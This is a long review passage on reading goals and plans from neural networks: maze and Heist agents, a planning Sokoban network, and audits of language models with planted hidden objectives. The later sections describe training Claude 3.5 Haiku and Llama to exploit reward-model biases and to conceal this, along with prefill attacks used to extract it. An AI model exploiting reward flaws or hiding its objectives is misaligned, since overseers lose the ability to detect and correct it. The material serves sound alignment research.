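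The top-right vector comes from *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023), a follow-up by the project's supervisor. Turner opened a corridor to the extreme top-right corner of a maze, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations in later runs drew the mouse to the top right, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. Subtracting the vector did nothing, and Turner has no explanation for this. A vector from one maze often worked in another, although one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. In one maze, adding the vector at 20 times the normal strength made the mouse's choices nonsensical. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

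Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks in the series, after predicting with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven. It worked on all but the one trained with the cheese fixed in the corner, where the cheese never affected the mouse's choices, though the result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous because that mouse seldom goes out of its way for cheese.

### Belief or desire?

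Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of a representation of the network's goal. A commenter on the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it could encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

The team answered first that the channels aren't interchangeable. Editing channel 42, for example, has a much more local effect than editing channel 55, as though each feeds a separate computation that favours cheese under slightly different conditions. They also argued that a motivation is whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target that tracks the cheese. Any motivation must consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, so it is unsurprising that one of them just records a location. The commenter accepted this but replied that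 editing beliefs won't reliably control a more capable agent, because such an agent makes complicated plans and a change to its picture of the world could lead to almost any behaviour. The team agreed, and said that reliable control wasn't their main aim.

The second answer makes the dispute partly verbal, but a goal-reading tool needs the distinction, since a cheese-avoiding agent would hold the same belief.

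The steering results favour the belief reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had exactly the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, which is easier to explain if it encodes a belief about a place than a desire. Adding the vector did nothing. If it stood for wanting cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek the cheese more strongly, but registering the cheese a second time would make little difference. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested this explanation early on. The top-right vector may also encode a belief. Mini and colleagues think it raises the priority of reaching the corner, but the two mazes used to compute it differ only in whether a corridor is open, so it could equally well represent an open path there. In that case, subtracting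 it in a maze with no such corridor would change little.

An agent that sometimes has reason to avoid the cheese would help distinguish a channel that encodes a belief about the cheese from one that encodes a desire for it. For example, the cheese could be worth +10 in blue-walled mazes and -10 in red-walled ones, with a small reward at an exit to give the mouse somewhere else to go. After training, a belief channel should look the same in both kinds of maze, and writing a false cheese into it should attract the mouse in blue mazes and repel it in red ones. A desire channel should change with the wall colour, and switching it on by hand should attract the mouse in both.

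Researchers could also run an easier check that needs no new training. They could compare channel 55 between mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese and mazes where it doesn't, with the cheese in the same position. If the channel is equally active in both, something else determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese, and a tool that reported cheese as the goal whenever channel 55 was active would have been wrong in the 28.6% of runs that didn't end at the cheese.

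### Where does the wrong turn come from?

A follow-up study of the same network looked for where the misgeneralization happens. It compared the network's activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Many channels in the last convolutional layer turned out to represent directions. The mouse goes up when the activations of channel 121 have a large sum, and right when those of channel 73 do.

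These directions led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often led to the corner when it was elsewhere. At decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the mouse went right 98% of the time in both situations. When the cheese was in the training region, going right always took the mouse toward it. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%. The later layers responded to the signal in the same way whichever destination it led to.

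The follow-up then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the unmodified network. This confirms that the channel causes upward moves. It is weaker evidence that the channel contains the misgeneralized goal, because going up less often usually helps a mouse get from the bottom left to the bottom right, whatever the reason for going up. Setting 16 important channels to zero in another maze did not stop the mouse from heading for the cheese, so the directions must also come from elsewhere in the network.

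The two analyses cover different stages of the computation. Halfway through the network, some channels mark where the cheese is. By the last convolutional layer, other channels mark which way to go next, but not whether the agent is heading for the cheese or the corner. The agent presumably chooses between cheese and corner somewhere between these stages, and neither analysis finds that choice. A tool applied at the first stage would detect a belief about where the cheese is, while a tool applied at the second would detect the next step of a plan.

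### One set of channels for four objects

Mini and colleagues' mouse had one object to look for. A later study used Heist, a maze game in which an agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. Langosco and colleagues had already used a modified version of Heist to show another kind of competing goal. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

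The later study trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and looked for the equivalent of cheese channels. At each step of the agent's walk through a T-shaped maze, the researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the corridor and recorded the activations. In the third and fourth layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, with no separate channels for blue keys, green keys and so on. Their activity rose and fell together along the walk, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931, but the overall level of activity differed between objects.

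That suggested a crude way to change the target. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could take any object first, and it took the blue key 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key, but only 52% of the time.

The researchers explain this with a mechanism they call spatial gating. In the channels they examined, values are strongly negative in the parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that spot rise to nearly zero. Raising all the values at once therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. To test this, the researchers held the values in three arms of the cross at zero without altering the maze. The agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. The effect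 depended on the location, not the object there, and 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce it.

Setting values to zero is a fairer test than adding a large constant, since zero is within the range these activations normally take. It still doesn't show that the gate represents a goal, because an object disappears from the maze as soon as the agent collects it. A change at that moment could reflect either that the object is no longer worth visiting or that it is no longer there. The study also covers only one small network, mostly at one point in its training.

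Even so, a tool tuned on cheese channels would have trouble with the Heist network. It would look for a channel with a peak of positive values at one location and name the object there as the goal. In Heist it would find channels that respond to every object, with no obvious way to tell which one is the goal. It might also ignore negative values, which mark where the agent will go in Heist. In channel 55 these values seem irrelevant, since Mini and colleagues could replace them all with a constant and steer the mouse about as well as before, so a tool-builder could reasonably conclude that they are noise.

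Sparse autoencoders separated the objects no better than the original channels, since their features also responded to several objects at different strengths. But a linear probe on the third layer could identify the object the agent was currently pursuing with 99.3% accuracy. The information was easy to read with labels, but it was not in the form people expected from the earlier network. Nobody knows whether the number of targets caused the difference, because the two networks also differ in depth, game and training.

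### Can training history predict the goal?

None of these studies explains why a network ends up with one goal rather than another. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing an agent's choices more than colour. They trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second goal in a second stage of training. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached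 first. They attribute the stronger influence of shape to the type of network, but Langosco's agents were convolutional networks too, so the particular shapes, colours and images must also matter. Researchers therefore can't assume which feature an untested agent has learned to follow.

The agents' preferences were orderly, although nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after a second stage of training that didn't involve those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

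They explain these patterns with a small model of learning. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features, w holds ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix S determines how readily each feature gains value. If the maze contains one object, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ ÷ (1 + eᵛ). Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, set here to 1.

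As an example with invented numbers, suppose S gives shape twice the weight of colour and has no cross-effects between features, and w starts at zero. An agent trained on a red cross will value a blue cross at 0.8 and a red ring at 0.2. If its second goal is a black ring, which shares nothing with the red cross, the value of the red cross stays at 1. If its second goal is a red ring, the agent already values that at 0.2 and has less to learn, so the value of the ring shape rises only to 0.64, compared with 0.8 for an agent trained on red rings from the start.

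Brown and Young fitted a single model with 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, while one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, all with the same type of network and learning algorithm, so the model may not apply to other kinds of agent.

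The model uses no activations, so a goal-reading tool could match its predictions using only the training record, just as a tool could pass some chess tests using only knowledge of chess. Agents are more informative when their choices differ from what their training history predicts.

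## What do planning networks trained on Sokoban add?

The maze studies found channels that mark where the cheese is and others that mark the next step, but not the computation between them. Researchers have worked out much of the corresponding computation in a network trained on Sokoban. They have read the network's planned moves from its activations, often dozens of steps ahead, and have traced in its weights how a plan forms. They can therefore check a tool's account of a plan in far more detail than in the maze networks, but it is less clear whether they can also check a tool's account of a goal.

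### Why one wrong push matters

A Sokoban player moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can push only one box at a time and has to get each one onto a marked square, or target. No push can free a box from a corner, so pushing one into the wrong corner is a permanent mistake, whereas the mouse in the mazes can undo a wrong turn by walking back.

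The usual reward gives the agent a short-term incentive to make such mistakes. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. An agent that always goes for the nearest reward may fill a target that blocks the way to the others, so it helps to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

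Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan from reward alone. Unlike AlphaZero, their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no search code and no built-in model of the game. Its memory is laid out like the level, with a set of numbers for every square. It updates each square's numbers by combining them with those of the neighbouring squares, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square.

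The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. If s is the memory, i the encoded picture of the level and f one pass through the layers, the update is s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i). The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an earlier computation.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the easiest unseen levels. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels. The picture didn't change during the pause, so the networks gained only extra computation, yet they solved about 5% more levels. A recurrent network whose memory had no grid layout did not improve with the pause.

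Guez and colleagues deliberately defined a planner by its behaviour, as a system that copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra thinking time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that another mechanism, such as a set of complex rules of thumb, could produce the same behaviour. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell whether it was planning.

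### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters. Six forced thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the original result. The agent often "paces", walking in a cycle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, so pacing looks like a mistake.

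The researchers suggest that the agent paces to give itself time to plan. Six steps reduce its reward by 0.6 points, which is little compared with the 10 points at stake. If so, the agent should pace less when it gets time to think without a penalty, and six forced thinking steps at the start did remove about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. The researchers also replaced cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

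They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in cycles, while the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same. Some cycles are probably accidents, though, and once a level becomes unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

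Someone who infers goals from moves might mistake pacing for incompetence, or for a sign that the agent values something about walking around. Thinking time also helps with a more serious ambiguity, which is whether a bad move comes from an unfinished plan or from a greedy preference for the point that each box earns at once. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it normally pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra time prevented this mistake without any change to the network's weights, which suggests that the plan was unfinished and not that the agent preferred the quick point.

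### A plan written on the squares

To read plans from a DRC, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes for two concepts, each labelled for every square of the level. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never.

These labels depend on what this particular agent will do, so no one can determine them from the picture of the level. The researchers let the agent finish the level and then label each earlier moment. The resulting labels are a better ground truth than the ones for king safety in chess, which came from another program's evaluation.

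Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, averaged over the five labels. The score for each label is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are right and R is the share of squares with that label that the probe identifies. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw picture. A probe given only the numbers for one square did almost as well as one that was also given the neighbouring squares, so the network stores its plan for a square in the numbers for that square.

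Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each attempt, when the plan is still forming. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The plan was worse when the agent began to pace, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at matched moments without pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 without pacing.

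Bush and colleagues applied their probes after each round of computation, which let them watch plans form. Pieces of route grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one example, the network first planned an attractive but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In another, it changed which target it planned to push a box to. Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. These examples are qualitative, and on their own they don't show how the network rejects a bad route.

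### Does the agent follow an edited plan?

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan guides behaviour by writing a different plan into the network. They added the probe's vector for a direction at squares along a detour and its vector for "never" at squares on the shorter route. They report in slides on the work that this could make the agent plan and follow the longer route, and that the same method worked for the boxes' routes.

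According to Taufeeque and colleagues, those tests used 200 simple handmade levels, and standard hard levels required a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction, the probe's score for that direction is h·p. They made the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) ÷ ‖p‖²

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. On average, editing the box plan changed the agent's move as intended in 49.3% of cases. They usually quote a more lenient score, 82.5%, for which they tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. They introduced this measure because the network seemed to ignore edits that would trap a box.

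Editing with the probe for the agent's own movements was much less effective, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% on the generous measure. The probe's F1 score was 72.3%, so this is another case where a probe reads something well but editing it changes little. The edits also seldom lasted. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They suspect that part of the difficulty was editing only one square, which then contradicted the rest of the plan.

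### How a plan grows

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the network compares several plans and picks the best. They had failed to find any value that the network assigned to each plan. The thinking time the network needed on a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

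Part of the same team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then studied the weights of the 1.29-million-parameter network in *Interpreting learned search*. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to 50. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times.

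To see how these channels work together, suppose a box stands at the top left of an open area, the target is at the bottom right, and the player has room to get behind the box. The arrows show which way the agent would push the box from each square.

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: ↓ or → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

First, kernels that read the picture start a plan at both the box and the target. The box activates the "down" and "right" channels at a1. The target activates the "right" channel at b3 and the "down" channel at c2, the squares that lead into it.

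Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces one square at a time. One kernel carries "down" from a1 to a2, and another carries "right" backward from b3 to a3. Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so the "down" route can turn right at a3, where it meets the piece growing back from the target. The route along the top also grows this way and turns at c1. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning a model of how actions change the situation, because they encode how a box moves. Negative values at walls and at the target stop a route from running through a wall or past the target.

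Two complete routes now compete at a1. In the channels for the near future, each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each direction's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus 0.5 times its rival's. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, they move to 0.54 and 0.46 after one round and to 0.82 and 0.18 after four. In the fifth round "right" falls below zero, leaving only "down" active. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions in a real level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

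The network also has to abandon routes that lead to dead ends. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a strong negative value, which the extension kernels carry back along the route as they do positive ones. This weakens the route as far back as the last fork, where another direction can replace it. In one 20×20 level, the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test on moments from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also come from the competition between directions.

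### Testing the account against the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by editing the channels directly, with the same generous measure of success as for the probes.

| What the researchers edited | Agent's move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
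| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-move channels, copied to all squares | 99.7% |

The highest scores, which came from editing the next-move channels, are the least informative about planning. Those channels come just before the network's output, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the move directly. The scores for agent movement are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

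A different test shows more directly where the plan is. The researchers replaced the memory in a group of channels with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting from a blank state. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6% when they did it to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. To check whether group size explained the difference, they also did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

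Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account of the weights to repair a failure. The network trained on 10×10 levels, but its kernels can run on a grid of any size once a simple probe replaces the final part that picks the move. It failed on long zig-zag corridors in every grid larger than 15×15, however much thinking time it had. The researchers saw that activity in the path channels faded on longer routes. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan in a 40×40 level got stuck in a loop.

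Path channels and extension kernels also appear in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the mechanism isn't a quirk of one training run. The account of the mechanism is still partial, because it doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In addition, 21 of the channels could not be interpreted.

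### What became of the value function

The full title of the 2025 version included the phrase "a transition model and value function". A value function forecasts reward, as a critic does, so finding one that the network uses to choose plans would be a step towards reading its goal. The evidence was that the strength of activity in the path channels determines which route the network keeps, and that signals for and against a route spread along it in both directions. In much of the text, the researchers called this mechanism "analogous" to a value function, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

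In one of their experiments, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two squares short, it chose the shorter one. So the network favours the route that connects to the target first, and it usually picks short routes only because they tend to connect sooner. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length.

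A forecast of reward should have been higher for the 7-square route. The strength of a route selects between plans, as a value function does, but it doesn't track a part of the reward that differs between them.

The published version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) leaves the value function out of its title and abstract. The abstract describes the stored plan, part of a transition model, and backtracking from obstacles. Taufeeque and colleagues' slides on the same research, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list "sort of a value function" among the findings. The abstract's narrower description fits the evidence better, because the experiments establish a mechanism that selects routes but don't show that it estimates how much reward they will bring.

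### Checking a plan and checking a goal

The 2025 version also presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. According to the slides, the researchers' wider aim is to tell whether a network is a mesa-optimizer and "what its true goal is". They have made a good case that this network plans, but they haven't tested what its goal is.

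A tool's account of a plan can fail because the agent doesn't make the predicted moves, because editing the activations that are supposed to hold the plan doesn't change the route, or because the kernels don't extend the route as the tool describes. A tool could pass one of these tests by luck or by using general knowledge of Sokoban, but that knowledge alone would make it hard to predict that this network's plans fade in long corridors or that it chooses the 13-square route.

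These levels can't show an account of the network's goal to be wrong in the same way. "It wants the boxes on the targets" is almost certainly a good description, but anyone could write it after reading the rules. The targets are visible in the picture, and in all these experiments putting boxes on them also earned reward. A network would make the same pushes whether it pursued reward, tried to put boxes on targets or simply moved boxes to squares of a certain colour.

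The choice of the 13-square route comes closest to distinguishing the network's goal from its reward, but it is weak evidence that they differ, because an agent that wanted the shortest route but stopped searching at the first one that worked would make the same choice. The experiment therefore shows a shortcut in the search, which may or may not reflect what the agent pursues.

Sokoban could supply the missing test if researchers trained a network on levels where two candidate goals coincide, as Langosco and colleagues did with the cheese and the corner. For example, every target in training could be red and next to a wall. The test levels would then contain red squares in the open and blue squares next to walls, with fewer boxes than colored squares. Because a DRC's plans grow backward from the squares it treats as targets, a plan-reading tool should identify those squares before the first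 push. Researchers could then check the tool's reading against the network's pushes, and edit the plan's starting points to test whether they determine where the boxes go.

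## How are objectives planted in language models, and can auditors find them?

Researchers who want to know a language model's goal in advance have to train one in, because no visible object marks the goal as a box does in Sokoban or cheese does in a maze. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective and built in a way to check that the model had learned it. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the objective.

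### An objective about reward models

Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model's scores guide the chatbot's training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about these mistakes could learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues planted this tendency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They call it reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever reward models score highly, even when users would dislike it.

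In the first stage, the researchers taught Haiku about an invented Oxford study that had found 52 biases in the industry's reward models. These made-up biases included preferring recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and health advice that doesn't tell the user to see a doctor. Another language model wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that treated the study as real, and the researchers trained Haiku on them. On multiple-choice questions about the invented facts, the trained model gave the right answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original Haiku, but its behaviour hardly changed.

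In the second stage, the researchers told this model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, and trained the model on the remaining questions and answers. These examples covered 47 of the biases. To hold out the other five, they discarded every exchange in which one of those five could have applied. For instance, one concerned answers in Spanish, so they discarded all the Spanish exchanges.

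The third stage used reinforcement learning. The model earned reward for exploiting the 47 biases and a large penalty for mentioning anything related to them. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to trick it into admitting what it was doing. On new prompts of this kind, the model discussed the biases in 39% of its responses before this stage and 3% afterwards.

### Why five biases were held out

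A model trained to exploit 47 reward-model biases may have learned 47 separate habits rather than a general objective of pleasing reward models. It might put chocolate in recipes only because training rewarded chocolate. The habits and the objective lead to the same behaviour wherever one of the 47 biases applies, much as heading for the cheese and heading for the corner did in the training mazes. They can lead to different behaviour on the five held-out biases, which the model had read about but was not trained to exploit. One of these is that reward models score a poem higher if it ends with an extra verse about the writing of the poem. The objective gives the model a reason to add that verse, but the 47 habits do not.

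Marks and colleagues took the responses in which a bias could have applied and measured the share in which the model applied it.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | Five held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the invented documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, and the rates don't start at zero because any model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe. Use of the held-out biases rose by 28 points, twice as much as use of the trained ones.

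In a second test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for the word "riveting". The model then answered a question about a different article. By the end of training, it adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. If training had only made the model more suggestible, the attribution should have made no difference.

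### How strong is this evidence?

The main worry is that the example answers were contaminated. The researchers read some of them and found a few that applied held-out biases. They therefore trained another model without the invented documents, and its use of the held-out biases was only 20% at the end of training. So the documents are largely responsible for the effect, but they might have worked by helping the model learn faster from those few answers.

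To rule that out, the researchers did a further run without the example answers, using only reinforcement learning after training on the documents. The model's use of the held-out biases still rose. In this run, an answer could still earn reward for a trained bias while also containing a held-out one, which would reinforce both. Marks and colleagues reply that most documents cover a single bias, so if the two kinds tend to appear together, the most likely reason is that the model associates both with pleasing reward models. The main result also held with two other choices of five held-out biases.

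The test with news articles is less convincing. The model that never saw the invented documents also came to favour the biases of reward models over those of mathematicians and the other groups, though less strongly on average, and the researchers don't know why.

Another explanation fits the held-out biases too. Some of the documents describe AI systems behaving in these ways, for example by suggesting odd recipes, as well as describing what reward models score highly. A model that had learned to imitate those systems would show the held-out biases without pursuing high scores. Auditors could test whether a model pursues high scores by showing it an article reporting that developers had fixed their reward models, which now penalize chocolate. A model that does should then leave out the chocolate, while one that follows habits or imitates the documents should keep adding it.

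Marks and colleagues define having an objective as behaving consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones. By that standard, there is good evidence that the model has the planted objective, although it still ignored the held-out biases more often than it followed them. A model could meet this definition without representing the objective internally, and a tool that reads activations could fail on such a model.

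### Four teams look for the objective

The teams first investigated the model freely. The organisers planned to point out the self-referential verses afterwards and ask what caused them and what related behaviours the model had. To succeed, a team had to find that the verses came from the model exploiting reward-model biases, and list more than 90% of those biases. Three teams of Anthropic researchers received the model's weights and samples of its training data. One sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, of which one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, of outside researchers, could only prompt the model.

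| Team | Access | Hours to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Success |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Success |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Success |
| 4 | Prompts only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Failure |

The key discovery was that the model had learned about the invented biases. One auditor made this discovery alone for Team 1, by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the sparse autoencoder features that were most active on the sentence's last token. After almost 200 features, the auditor found one that was most active on the invented documents. Most of the auditor's colleagues in California were still asleep, so the organisers split the group in two and let the others continue as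 Team 2.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting its odd behaviour. They found a feature that was active when an answer abruptly changed subject, for example to a film recommendation, and they examined similar features. One of these led to 44 training examples from which the researchers had forgotten to delete the scratchpad. The team used the scratchpad's label in prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model has to continue. Finally, they listed the odd behaviours in a prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

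Team 3 made the model start hundreds of replies with a supposedly private note about what it should not mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, and the team planned to search the training data for those terms. Before doing so, the team found a document about the biases by accident when it searched for "Carlos Mendoza", an invented name that the language model kept reusing when it wrote the documents.

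Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained in each odd behaviour directly. The training data would have helped them rule this out, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so the hours they spent are weak evidence about which method is best. Before the game, a tester with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tried it on a prototype and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

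### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

Marks and colleagues at first thought Team 1's feature had revealed knowledge the model was hiding. They later entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which uses a small separate model to rank documents by similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal what that model knows. For this sentence, the sparse autoencoder may only have matched one text about AI behaviour with others.

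The sparse autoencoder did better on inputs that don't mention AI. When the researchers used a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, semantic search usually failed, but they could still find the feature with the sparse autoencoder. Two features about the biases were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. This suggests that information about the biases is present even when the conversation has nothing to do with them. But the researchers knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they thought of checking the marker only after seeing such a feature there.

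Access to the training data helped the auditors more than access to activations did. All three successful teams made the key discovery by finding training documents that state the secret outright. Using sparse autoencoders also depended on these documents, since auditors recognised the key feature by the documents that activated it.

Auditors could have found the planted objective just by questioning the model. In one of Team 3's prefill attacks, 11% of the replies mentioned reward models or training from human feedback, even though the model had been trained on attacks of this kind. When the researchers had the model continue plain text about "the assistant" instead of holding a conversation, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the biases. Anyone who asked about the Oxford study by name could get the model to list all 52 biases.

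All these methods find what the model has learned about reward models, but auditors still have to infer its objective. After the first stage of training, the model had already learned about the biases but hardly acted on them, so an auditor might have found much the same documents and features in it. The teams could infer the objective because the model's odd behaviour matched the list of biases. Auditing the first-stage model as well would show whether any tool can distinguish a model that has only learned about the biases from one that exploits them.

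### A public replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on the same invented documents. They replaced the example answers and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The better answer in each pair was the one that exploited more of the trained biases.

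This model also came to use the five held-out biases more often. It generalised less well when the researchers trained it only on the high-scoring answers, so researchers have to repeat the held-out test whenever they plant the objective in a different way. After training against admissions, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner had been given that objective beforehand. Having the model continue plain text, which had worked on the original model, now revealed almost nothing.

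Sheshadri and colleagues also applied a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active on those documents and also when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals, recommended films or urged the user to vote. A shared objective, unlike separate habits, would explain why such different behaviours have a feature in common. But in the original Llama, the same feature is active on chemistry, technology and machine learning, so an auditor might not have guessed what it meant. The researchers didn't run a blind audit to check. Switching the feature off would test whether the behaviours depend on it. If they do, they should all weaken.

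### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method used probing questions with answers edited to remove any confession. The stricter method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

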